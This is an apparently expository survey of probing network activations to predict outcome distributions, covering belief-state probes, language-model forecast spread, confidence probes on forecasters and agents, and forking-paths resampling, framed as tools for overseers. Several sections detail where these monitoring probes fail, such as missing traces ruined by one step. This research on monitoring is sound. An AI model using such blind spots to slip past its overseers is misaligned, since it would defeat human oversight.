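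If the probe reads the network's activations before the agent chooses an action, its prediction mixes the outcomes of different actions. Suppose an agent will take the introduction's risky action with probability 0.3 and the safe one otherwise. Before it chooses, its probability of winning 10 is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Once it has chosen the risky action, the probability is 0.2. Some networks output an action without ever processing it as an input, so they have no activations from after the choice for the probe to read. For these networks, the evaluator can give the probe a separate set of outputs for each action and train each set on rollouts that begin with that action.

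The best layer to probe has to be found by trial. Leela's look-ahead was easiest to decode after layer 12 of 15, while the three layers of the Sokoban network differed little. The evaluator can train the same probe on every layer and compare the results on validation data. The final score should come from separate test data, because the best of many layers will look better than it is on the data used to pick it.

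The form of the output depends on the outcome.

| Output | Suitable outcomes | Training loss | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probability for each category | Win, draw or loss; harm or no harm | Log loss | Differences within a category |
| Quantiles | Returns, delays and other numbers | Pinball loss | Events rarer than the lowest level |
| Mean and variance | Numbers with one bell-shaped peak | Gaussian log loss | Separate peaks and lopsided tails |

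If μ and σ² are the predicted mean and variance and y is the outcome, the Gaussian log loss is, up to a constant,

L = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

This form needs only two outputs, but it can mislead even when both are exact. The risky action has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4.5. A bell curve with these values gives a 41% chance of losing anything, but the true chance is 80%. It also gives a 9% chance of losing more than 5, although the worst possible loss is 1.25. For the same reason, in the work with language models described below, Piskorz and colleagues trained their probes to output quantiles instead of assuming a bell curve.

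### Sampling outcomes and splitting the data

The labels can be rollout results or the agent's own repeated answers, depending on which the evaluator wants to predict. Either way, the probe can learn from individual samples, because log loss and pinball loss train it to predict frequencies and quantiles, respectively, without anyone calculating them first. One sample per situation can be enough for training, because the probe combines information from similar situations, but testing takes more. An evaluator with 10,000 rollouts might train on 6,000 situations with one rollout each and test on 40 others with 100 rollouts each.

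All the samples from one situation must stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the probe could memorise that 24 of a situation's 80 training samples ended in harm and correctly predict about 30% for the remaining 20, without learning anything that applies to other situations. A probe with tens of thousands of inputs can do this easily. Related situations, such as consecutive positions from one game or overlapping stretches of one time series, should also stay together. If the evaluator plans to use the probe on a new kind of situation, the fairest test is to leave one kind out of training and test the probe on it.

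### Reading a language model's spread of forecasts

Piskorz and colleagues built such a probe for language models that forecast the next number in a series. They write the series as text, with commas between the numbers, and read the activations at the final comma, before the model has written any of its forecast. Their main model, Llama-2-7B, writes numbers one digit at a time, so the size of a large number isn't fixed until the model places the decimal point or stops.

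Predicting the distribution of complete numbers from the model's activations is harder than reading its next-token probabilities, because at the point where the probe is applied, those probabilities reveal almost nothing about that distribution. For a series that stays between −1 and 1, the next token will nearly always be a zero or a minus sign, whatever the rest of the forecast is.

The probe receives the activations of the last eight layers, 25 to 32, with 4,096 numbers per layer and 32,768 in total. The probe's targets are the 100 forecasts per series that Piskorz and colleagues sampled from the model. At each step, they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability, a common setting. This removes some of the model's rarest forecasts, so the tails the probe learns can be thinner than those of the model's full distribution.

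The synthetic series include sine waves, combinations of waves and pure noise, at four scales from [−1, 1] to [−10,000, 10,000]. With ordinary training, errors on the largest numbers would swamp all the others. The probe therefore predicts a number y in two parts:

y = r × 10ᵐ.

For example, −347 is −3.47 × 10². One part of the probe picks the exponent m, and another predicts r. When the probe predicted the model's average forecast on the smallest scale, its mean squared error was 0.0061, compared with 0.0092 for an ordinary network with a hidden layer of the same size.

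To recover the spread, they trained the probe with the pinball loss to output seven quantiles, at levels of 2.5%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 97.5%. The 5% and 95% quantiles form a 90% interval. Coverage here means the share of the model's own sampled forecasts that fall inside this interval.

| Data used for training and testing | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Synthetic series, separately at each of the four scales | 90.5% to 91.3% |
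| Real series, with the same datasets in training and test | 88.5% |
| Real series, tested on datasets left out of training | 82.1% |
| Trained on synthetic series, tested on real ones | 67.7% |

On the synthetic data, the 50% intervals covered between 48.2% and 52.7% of the samples, and the 95% intervals covered between 95.4% and 96.1%. Probes for two other models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, did about as well. The intervals were also wider for series where the model's forecasts varied more. The predicted distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, relative to the median, closely followed the corresponding distance in the samples.

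Piskorz and colleagues tested individual layers from 16 to 32. Information about spread was distributed fairly evenly across them, while information about the average forecast was more concentrated, especially in layer 30. Combining layers helped in both cases.

### How far the intervals can be trusted

The figures for synthetic series may be too high because of how Piskorz and colleagues split the data. They cut 120 windows from each longer series, ten at each of twelve lengths, and randomly assigned the windows to training and test sets. Nearly every test window would then have had windows from the same series in the training set. The 88.5% for real series may be too high for the same reason.

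The 82.1% comes from a cleaner test, in which Piskorz and colleagues divided 31 real datasets, such as daily births in the United States and monthly airline passengers, into five groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other four. About 18% of the model's forecasts fell outside the probe's intervals, which should have missed only 10%. With a probe trained on synthetic data, 32% fell outside. They suspect that differences in magnitude are mainly responsible, since the real forecasts range from about 10⁻³ to 10¹³, and a probe trained on numbers below 10,000 has no exponent to choose for a number in the trillions.

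Coverage also hides errors on individual series, because intervals that are too wide for some can offset intervals that are too narrow for others. On the smallest scale, the predicted median differed from the median of the samples by 0.05 on average, but the predicted 5% and 95% quantiles were each off by 0.40. This error is large for series that mostly stay between −1 and 1, even though coverage on synthetic data was almost perfect. Part of the error may come from the targets, since only five of 100 samples lie below the 5% quantile and a few unusual forecasts can move it a long way. An overseer worried about rare harms would rely on these outer quantiles.

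Once trained, the probe is faster than sampling. Reading one median took 0.034 seconds, while drawing 100 samples took 3.28 seconds. But the evaluator must first collect the samples needed to train the probe, and must train a new probe for each model.

The probe's target is the spread of the model's own output, so good coverage does not show that the intervals fit the real next number. Piskorz and colleagues compared single forecasts with the real number on the smallest scale. The probe's estimate of the model's average forecast had a mean squared error of 0.0562, close to the 0.0555 of the actual average. They did not make this comparison for the intervals, so the results do not show whether the model is uncertain where it should be.

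They also don't show that Llama-2-7B itself represents the spread. The activations at the final comma also contain information about the earlier numbers, and a probe with a hidden layer may be able to compute from those numbers how variable the forecasts will be. A probe trained on the raw series would show how much of the original probe's success this could explain, but Piskorz and colleagues report no such control for the quantiles.

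### Belief states as points in a triangle

An evaluator can also decode what an agent believes about the present and then calculate what those beliefs imply for the future. This approach suits environments that the agent can only partly observe.

If the environment has three possible hidden states, a belief state is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where one state is certain at each corner and all three are equally likely at the centre. With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape called a simplex.

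Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, build on work by Shai and colleagues (2024), who recovered the geometry of belief states from a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. The sequences came from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces a visible symbol as it goes. Anyone who knows the rules of such a process can use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact belief state after each sequence. The probe is then a linear map

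b̂ = Wh + c

from the activations h to a point in the simplex. If it works on new sequences, then sequences that should lead to the same belief are mapped to the same point, even if their symbols differ.

Kamel and colleagues argue that a network trained to predict the next token needs such a belief. If z stands for the hidden state, the probability of the next token x is

P(x | history) = Σ_z P(x | z, history) P(z | history),

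and the last factor is the belief state. They conclude that the network must carry at least as much information as the belief. This seems too strong, because the network only has to get the sum right. Two different beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next token, and the network could work out the difference later, when it matters, from the text it still has. Whether a given network stores its full belief therefore has to be tested.

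A network might also store a belief in a form that a linear map to probabilities would misread. Kamel and colleagues describe how a transformer could keep track of which of two coins someone is tossing. Suppose coin A lands heads with probability 0.8 and coin B with probability 0.4. Each head doubles the odds in favour of A, and each tail divides them by three. The network could add ln 2 for every head and subtract ln 3 for every tail, along one direction in its activations. After three heads and a tail, starting from even odds, the total is

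3 ln 2 − ln 3 ≈ 0.98,

which corresponds to odds of 8 to 3, or a probability of 0.73 for coin A. A linear probe could recover the 0.98, but the evaluator would still need a logistic function to turn it into a probability. It is worth trying both kinds of probe.

### From a belief state to an outcome distribution

Once the evaluator has decoded a belief state b, the probability of an outcome o after an action a is

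P(o | a) = Σ_s b(s) P(o | s, a),

where the sum runs over the hidden states s.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder on a server to free up disk space. The folder may be unused, it may be in use by a running program, or it may hold the only copy of important data. The table gives an invented belief state, decoded just before the command runs, and the probabilities of three outcomes in each hidden state.

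| Hidden state | Belief | Space freed safely | Program crashes | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| In use | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Only copy | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Outcome distribution | | 0.766 | 0.154 | 0.080 |

The chance of freeing the space safely is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.766, and the other columns are calculated the same way. A probe that output only the most likely hidden state would give "unused", for which the risk of losing data is zero, while the full belief state implies a risk of 8%.

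New evidence changes the agent's belief and therefore the outcome distribution. Suppose the agent checks for open files and finds none. This result has a probability of 0.9 if the folder is unused or the only copy, and 0.1 if a program is using it. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities become 0.85 that the folder is unused, 0.03 that a program is using it, and 0.12 that it is the only copy. The chance of success rises from 77% to 87%, but the risk of losing data also rises, from 8% to 9.7%, because both the harmless state (unused) and the most dangerous one (only copy) become more likely. An overseer who saw only the chance of success would miss this increase in risk.

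The resulting distribution only partly reflects what the agent expects. The belief comes from the agent's activations, but the evaluator supplied the consequences, perhaps by running the command on test servers in each state. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that backups exist, and so expects that deleting the only copy would lose it for good just 10% of the time. Its own estimate of the risk is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The calculated 8% is a better warning to the overseer, but it overstates the risk the agent expects.

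The same method can cover events many steps ahead. Kamel and colleagues give a proof that, for a fixed policy, the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of this kind. The proof assumes that, given the current hidden state, the past does not affect the future. This is reasonable for the immediate result of one command, but most agents remember what they have seen, and their later actions depend on it. An agent that has read a warning about the folder may stop to make a backup, while another agent facing the same hidden state with the same belief may not. The evaluator should therefore fill in the table for longer horizons using rollouts in which the agent keeps its actual history.

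### Winning chances in a poker model

Kamel and colleagues looked for beliefs of this kind in a network that had learnt poker from text. They trained the network, which has 87 million parameters and the design of GPT-2, an early language model, on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. In this game, players each have two private cards and share up to five others. The simulated players bet according to estimates of their winning chances and randomly chosen styles of play, including how often they bluffed.

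The researchers then hid every private card except player one's and trained a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer to predict that player's chance of winning, which they had estimated by simulation. On test data, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated chances, averaged over several training runs. That corresponds to about 35% of the variance, so the probe recovered the chance of winning only roughly. It was most accurate on the earliest layers and less accurate deeper in the network.

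A player's chance of winning is an average over everything the player cannot see, so even a perfect probe for it would not recover the belief state. Against one opponent, the chance can be 50% in two different situations. In the first, all five shared cards are on the table, and half of the opponent's possible hands, weighted by how likely they are, beat the player's. In the second, one shared card is still to come, and the player is sure what the opponent holds and is losing, but half of the remaining cards would give the player the winning hand. The player should expect to learn something from the opponent's next bet only in the first situation. To distinguish the two, a probe would have to assign a probability to each possible opposing hand, of which there are 990 once the player has seen seven cards.

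The probe for winning chances could also do fairly well in early layers by using the visible cards alone, without any belief about the other players. Player one's cards and the shared cards are in the text, and they determine the rank of the hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A nonlinear probe identified this rank with about 98% accuracy, again in the early layers, and better hands win more often. Kamel and colleagues report no comparison with a probe trained directly on the visible cards.

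They suggest that deeper layers lose information about the winning chance because they keep only what the network needs to predict tokens. If so, the network's predictions may make little use of the winning chance that the probe reads. The result also does not fit well with the theory in the same paper, which predicts that a linear probe will suffice if the network stores its belief linearly. A nonlinear probe may be doing some of the calculation itself.

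Kamel and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions and saw triangles like those in work on hidden Markov models. They propose that the corners could represent certainty about a hand's rank and the interior a mixture of possibilities, and leave testing this to future work. However, any three clusters of points can form a triangle, and a player who can see the cards has no reason to be uncertain about the hand's current rank.

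A more direct test would keep the visible cards fixed, change only the opponents' bets, and compare the decoded winning chance with the correct one for each betting history. In the simulated games, players with strong hands were more likely to raise, so a large raise by an opponent should usually lower player one's estimated chance of winning. A probe that responds only to the visible cards would output the same estimate before and after the raise.

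## Probing language models for their chance of success

A language model acts by writing, and the outcome is whether its answer is right. This outcome is easier to label than most because a program or a second model can compare the answer with a known one. Researchers have therefore trained many probes to predict whether an answer will be right.

### One number about the model's own answer

"My answer will be right" depends on the model's policy as well as its knowledge. Suppose we ask a model which British city was the first European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow, but when we sample many replies, 70% name York and 30% name Glasgow. The model's chance of being right on this question is

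P(right | question) = Σₐ π(a) P(a is correct) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3,

where π(a) is the probability that the model gives answer a. If we instead made the same model always give its likeliest answer, its chance would drop to 0, although it would know exactly as much as before.

Once the model has written "York", the chance that this answer is right is 0. An evaluator can train a probe to predict either the chance that the model will answer the question correctly or the chance that a given answer is correct. A probe that gives 0.3 to every reply to this question is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish "York" replies from "Glasgow" replies.

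Either number contains much less information than an outcome distribution, because it divides all outcomes into only two groups. For example, two plans for cleaning up a server may each succeed with probability 0.9, but one leaves the server unchanged if it fails, while the other erases a database.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) credit Kadavath and colleagues (2022) with introducing P(IK), the "probability that I know". P(IK) is a model's estimate of the chance that it will answer a question correctly, made before it has settled on an answer. Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly.

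### Probes on a news forecaster

Sarfati and colleagues mainly study Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning to predict news events. Most prompts contain a question and five news articles. The model reasons in writing, then gives a short answer and a probability that the answer is right. Another language model judges whether the answer matches what happened, and the probe uses this judgement as its label.

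A reasoning trace may contain thousands of tokens, each with its own activations, so the probe has to condense them. Sarfati and colleagues tried three ways of pooling. Mean pooling averages the activations over all tokens, and attention pooling takes a weighted average with learnt weights. Covariance pooling computes

φ(X) = (1/N)(XL)ᵀ(XR),

where X holds the activations of one layer at N tokens, and the learnt matrices L and R reduce each token's activations to a few features. The result shows which features tend to be active at the same token. For example, suppose two features are each active at half of the tokens. Their averages are the same whether they are active together or at different times, but their entry in φ(X) is not.

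Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on all 36 layers. Attention probes discriminated well but were overconfident, while covariance probes discriminated about as well and were better calibrated. They chose a covariance probe at layer 21, which had less than half the calibration error of the model's stated confidence. They then trained probes on two other models, which they had not adapted to forecasting.

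| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the Eternis model, the probe ranks answers no better than the stated confidence does. Its probabilities are better scaled because it learnt the scale from thousands of labelled outcomes. An evaluator could use the same outcomes to rescale the stated confidence, which might close much of the gap. Sarfati and colleagues rescaled stated confidence in a test on mathematics. For a model already trained to state calibrated confidence, the rescaled statements had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other signal they tried.

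The evidence seems stronger for the two GLM models, because the probe also ranks their answers better. But a model sometimes writes its answer or a probability during its reasoning, where the probe can detect it. Without those cases, the probe's advantage in AUROC was still 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, and the confidence interval included zero.

The probe was also less well calibrated on questions from unfamiliar sources. On questions from Al Jazeera, its calibration error was 0.140, three times its error on the original test questions, though the stated confidence had a higher error, 0.178.

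To test whether the probe responds to evidence, Sarfati and colleagues removed single articles from prompts or inserted a fabricated one. When the model's stated probability changed, the output of a similar probe moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. The model's written reasoning reflected such changes less reliably. Removing an article clearly changed the forecast in 460 cases, and in 107 of these the reasoning did not change beyond its normal variation. The probe's output still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79% of those 107 cases. These results are hard to explain if the probe only recognises the topic of the question.

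### Forecasts that are fixed before the reasoning

Probes that read the Eternis model at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning, reached an AUROC of about 0.76. Sarfati and colleagues examined this further in a 32-billion-parameter version. They forced the model to answer at once by inserting an empty reasoning block and the opening of the answer.

On the main test set, the forced answer matched the model's most common answer after free reasoning on 67% of questions. Stated confidence hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%.

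The forced answer also gives access to more than one number. Sarfati and colleagues took the eight most probable answers, rescaled their probabilities pᵢ to add up to one, and measured the spread by the entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and ln 8 ≈ 2.1 when all eight are equally likely. After reasoning, the model correctly answered 56% of the questions in the lowest-entropy third, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the highest-entropy third.

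The spread is therefore useful for ranking questions, but its probabilities don't measure the chance that an answer is right. In the third of questions with the lowest spread, the model put nearly all its probability on a single answer and was still wrong 44% of the time. The probabilities can't account for a correct answer that isn't among the candidates, and Sarfati and colleagues found that this was usually the case when a forced answer was wrong.

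The spread can still save computation. A simple classifier used it and related signals to select which questions the model should answer immediately. This cut generated tokens by 30% to 47%, with accuracy within about one percentage point of full reasoning.

### Training a model to state its probe's confidence

Many users can access a language model only through text, so they can't run a probe on its activations. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use a probe during training to teach the model to state better probabilities.

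Xi and colleagues replaced the stated confidence rather than rescaling it, citing a 2026 finding by Kumaran that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer or abstain much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If so, stated confidence mainly reflects how willing the model is to commit to an answer.

Their linear probe reads the activations at the last token before the answer. They trained it on 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested it on new questions from TriviaQA and three other datasets. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

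| Questions | Share right | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

A constant forecast of 0.07 would have had almost no error on the last set, so the probe's low error there doesn't show that it could pick out the few correct answers.

To transfer the probe's probabilities to the model, Xi and colleagues sampled 20 reasoning traces for each training question and scored each trace with the probe. They replaced every confidence number in the trace with the probe's score and changed nothing else. Another language model checked that the wording suited the new number, so that "definitely true" did not appear next to a confidence of 35. They then trained the base version of the model on one trace per question.

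In one of their traces, the model answered the City of Culture question with "York" and gave a confidence of 85. The answer was wrong, and the probe gave it a 0.665 probability of being correct. The training text therefore uses 66 instead of 85, which is closer to the truth but still too high.

After training, the calibration error of Qwen3-14B's statements fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA, and from an average of 0.542 to 0.113 on the other three sets. A variant that labelled every trace with the average probe score for its question, ignoring differences between answers to the same question, had an even lower error of 0.099 on the other three sets.

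The variant loses little because the probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. Among answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for a second model, Ministral-3-8B. Picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote. The controls described later test whether such probes measure anything beyond the difficulty of the question.

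Neither method helps much when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. A majority vote picks that answer, and the samples show no disagreement that would reveal the error. The probe would have to detect the error from the activations alone, and if it responds mainly to how familiar a question looks, it may give the wrong answer a high score. A model trained on such scores would then state the error confidently.

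The probe's calibration also depends on the kind of question. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the TriviaQA probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the answers were correct. An evaluator would need labelled mathematics problems to recalibrate it.

A control experiment provides some evidence that the probe's scores reflect information the model already had. Xi and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the share of each question's sampled answers that were correct. These labels were better estimates of accuracy than the probe's scores, but the resulting model was less well calibrated. They suggest that a model can learn to state what its activations already encode, but can only memorise the remaining variation in the labels.

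### Failures that a calibrated probe misses

A well-calibrated probe can still give high scores to wrong answers, and an overseer who inspects only low-scoring answers will miss those errors.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied which errors a probe misses in this way. They had two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, solve hard mathematics problems, and divided each reasoning trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. From many points along a wrong trace, they sampled 8 or 16 continuations and recorded the share that reached the right answer. If V_t is the probability of success from step t, the best value still to come is

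V*_t = max V_s over all s ≥ t.

They treated a trace as unrecoverable once V*_t fell to 0.1 or below. For example, if the success rates at five successive points are 0.6, 0.1, 0.4, 0 and 0, the trace is still recoverable at the second point, because the rate later rises to 0.4, but it becomes unrecoverable at the fourth.

This gives three types of failure. In a capability gap, the trace is unrecoverable from the start because the model almost never solves the problem. In a near miss, the trace stays recoverable throughout but ends in a wrong answer. The remaining traces begin with a reasonable chance of success and lose it at a particular step.

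The probe was trained only on whether final answers were right. It was well calibrated overall, but in the larger model it gave a probability of success of at least 0.5 to 81% of the traces that one step had ruined, compared with 47% of the near misses. For capability gaps, the figure was within two percentage points of 81%. The probe is therefore least useful on failures that trying again would not fix, including problems that the model consistently gets wrong.

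Part of this difference reflects the length and difficulty of the problems. After Subhnil and colleagues controlled for these and two other variables, ruined traces were still 12.5 percentage points more likely than near misses to escape detection in the larger model, but only 3.7 points more likely in the smaller model.

A second probe, trained partly on the success rates of the continuations, reversed the order. For a random pair of one ruined trace and one near miss, the original probe scored the ruined trace higher 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second probe. Both probes read the same layers of the same model. Their training differed in several ways, so the labels alone may not explain the reversal, but it shows that how a probe ranks failures can depend on its designer's choices.

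Much of the probe's ability to detect wrong answers could also come from features of the text. A classifier given only features such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked had an AUROC of 0.77 on the larger model, compared with 0.81 for the probe. None of the single probes that Subhnil and colleagues tested located the step that ruined the answer better than a simple rule based on the length of the trace.

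In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) paused models in the middle of mathematics problems and had them write a question for a "teacher", usually another copy of the same model. A probe compared the activations before and after the question and predicted the share of continuations that would be correct. Before the teacher replied, the probe's Brier score ranged from 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.121 for the largest. These scores are hard to judge without the base rates, because always forecasting 88% for a model that is right 88% of the time would score 0.106.

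Luo and colleagues then gave the model the teacher's answer and had it rewrite its last step when the probe score was low. These interventions were as likely to spoil a correct trace as to fix a wrong one.

### Resampling every fork in a text

The chance of being right is the sum of the probabilities of many possible endings. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduces forking-paths analysis to recover these endings separately.

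The procedure starts from one complete answer, called the base path. At each token, the researchers look up which other tokens the model might have written there and how probable each was. They substitute each sufficiently probable alternative, sample a batch of continuations and record the final answers. The outcome distribution at position t is the weighted average

o_t = Σ_w p(w | earlier text) o_{t,w},

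where o_{t,w} is the distribution of final answers after the model writes token w.

One of their examples asks for the British head of state, and the reasoning begins by stating the current year. Suppose the model writes "2021" with probability 0.6 and "2024" with probability 0.4. After "2021", 95% of continuations end with Queen Elizabeth, and after "2024" only 5% do. Just before the year, the probability of "Queen Elizabeth" is

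0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59.

Once the model has written "2021", it jumps to 0.95. By the time the model writes the name, the probability of the next token is near 1, which hides how close the model came to giving a different answer.

Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks and used a statistical model to locate sudden changes. In one question about films, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token, when nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara. Some answers forked at tokens as minor as a punctuation mark.

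They interpret these probabilities as the model's degree of belief. It is safer to treat them as a reference distribution for the model's final answer, because a model could reach a fork without having estimated which answer each branch leads to.

The method can require millions of tokens for a single base path. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow et al., 2026) reduces this number by using the shape of the curves. When o_t is estimated from hundreds of samples at each position, it stays nearly flat for long stretches and changes sharply only at a few forks. Most of the smaller jumps in earlier analyses were therefore sampling noise.

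The version that uses less compute first detects the forks and splits the text at them. Within each stretch, it pools the answers from neighbouring positions, giving more weight to closer ones. With five samples at every fourth token, this smoothing was as accurate as taking five times as many samples without it. With 100 samples, smoothing did not improve accuracy.

The method reduces computation least near forks, the most interesting parts of the curve. At the largest forks, smoothing was slightly worse than using the raw counts. Near forks, sampling every 16th token more than doubled the error compared with sampling every fourth. The method's 90% intervals contained the observed values only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop it, so Bigelow and colleagues recommend ignoring them.

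### Whether activations predict the spread

If a model represents its possible endings in advance, a probe should be able to estimate their probabilities without resampling. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.2 3B, a small language model, with ten multiple-choice algebra questions. They used forking-paths analysis to calculate the outcome distribution o_t at each token, then trained linear probes to predict the whole distribution from the model's activations at that token.

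They scored the probes by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(o, q) = Σₖ oₖ ln(oₖ/qₖ),

where o is the distribution from resampling and q is the probe's prediction. It is 0 for a perfect prediction.

The text written so far carries information about the likely answer, so a probe might succeed by using information about that text in the activations. Zur and colleagues therefore trained a second set of probes on a different model, Gemma-2 2B, which processed the same text. At layer 8, the probes' forecasts had a divergence of 0.11 with Llama's own activations and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 1.53 for a forecast that gave every answer the same probability.

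Suppose that only two answers are possible and that the true probability of one is 0.6. Predicting about 0.37 for that answer would give a divergence of 0.11, and predicting about 0.30 would give 0.19. Another model's reading of the text could provide most of the improvement over the uniform forecast. The remaining difference, 0.08, is the evidence that Llama's activations contain additional information about its own future.

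That evidence is limited because the test tokens came from the same ten answers as the training tokens. *Forking Fast* showed that neighbouring tokens usually have almost the same outcome distribution, so a probe could do well by identifying which part of an answer a token came from. The difference might also arise because Gemma, the smaller model, follows the algebra less well. A stronger test would use new questions and several comparison models.

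Zur and colleagues also tried to change Llama's final answers. They averaged its activations over 500 solutions that ended in a chosen answer, subtracted the average for solutions that ended otherwise, and added the difference to the activations as the model wrote. In one problem about the price of a book, this often produced the chosen answer until the model wrote the word "loss". After that it almost never worked, and resampling showed that the chosen answer had become very unlikely. The model was easiest to redirect while several answers were still possible. Across four problems, the intervention's success had an average correlation of 0.64 with the chosen answer's probability without the intervention.

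These forks are compatible with the finding that forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins, because the studies examined different questions. Zur and colleagues chose their four steering problems because the most common answer to each appeared in only four to six of ten samples. Sarfati and colleagues used whole sets of news questions, and reasoning changed the answer on about a third of them. An evaluator therefore has to measure how much the answers vary for each question.

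### Agents that forecast their own success

An agent that edits code or searches the web may take dozens of steps, and each result can change its plan. Its chance of success is the chance that the whole run succeeds. Even for short coding tasks, the chances that models state tend to be too high. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. All of them overestimated their success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve.

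Kaddour and colleagues studied longer tasks, 100 software repairs that needed changes to four files on average. A fresh agent built on the same model forecast the success of each run from either the task description or the finished repair. The forecasting agent was therefore predicting the success of another copy, without access to that copy's activations.

| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the repair | AUROC before | AUROC after |
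|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than forecasts made after it, although the later forecaster could see the repair. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair makes the forecaster more confident and draws its attention away from the difficulty of the task. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant.

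Forecasts during a run were no more helpful. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, passing the true success rate of 27%. But it fell by about the same amount in successful and failed runs, and the forecasts' AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, so an average that matches the true rate at some moment is not evidence that the agent has learnt how its run is going.

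The wording of the prompt also affected the forecasts. When Kaddour and colleagues prompted the forecaster to look for bugs, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. On one faulty repair, the forecast fell from 85% with the ordinary prompt to 25% with the bug-hunting prompt, because the forecaster then found that a later function would discard the new data. For GPT, however, the bug-hunting prompt lowered forecasts almost equally for good and bad repairs. Rescaling the original forecasts reduced the error further, to 0.01.

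Agreement between models was little evidence that they were right. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) studied agents that research a question online and found that their uncertainty midway through a run did not determine its outcome. The paper explains that these agents often switch lines of search, so they may recover from low confidence or fail despite high confidence.

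Some of this uncertainty may be impossible to remove halfway through a run. If every run has a 35% chance of success at that point, even correct forecasts would all be 0.35 and have an AUROC of 0.5. Rollouts from the halfway point would show whether an agent's forecasts are poor or the outcome is not yet determined.

### Training on how episodes end

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to improve its forecasts. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, states at every step how likely the current episode is to succeed. If it states c, and Y is 1 for an eventual success and 0 for a failure, its reward includes

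1 − (c − Y)².

The reward is one minus the Brier score, so the agent maximizes its average reward by stating the true probability. Hathidara used three simulated environments: household tasks, text adventures and an online shop. The table gives the AUROC on recorded episodes.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and text length alone | After training, with both removed |
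|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld (adventures) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two of the environments, a formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's text predicted success better than the trained agent did. Episodes end when the agent completes the task, so one that reaches a late step is more likely to fail. The last column shows how well the agent's forecasts distinguish success from failure after Hathidara removes what step number and text length can predict. The trained agent's forecasts remain well above chance, whereas the untrained agent's fall to between 0.48 and 0.53.

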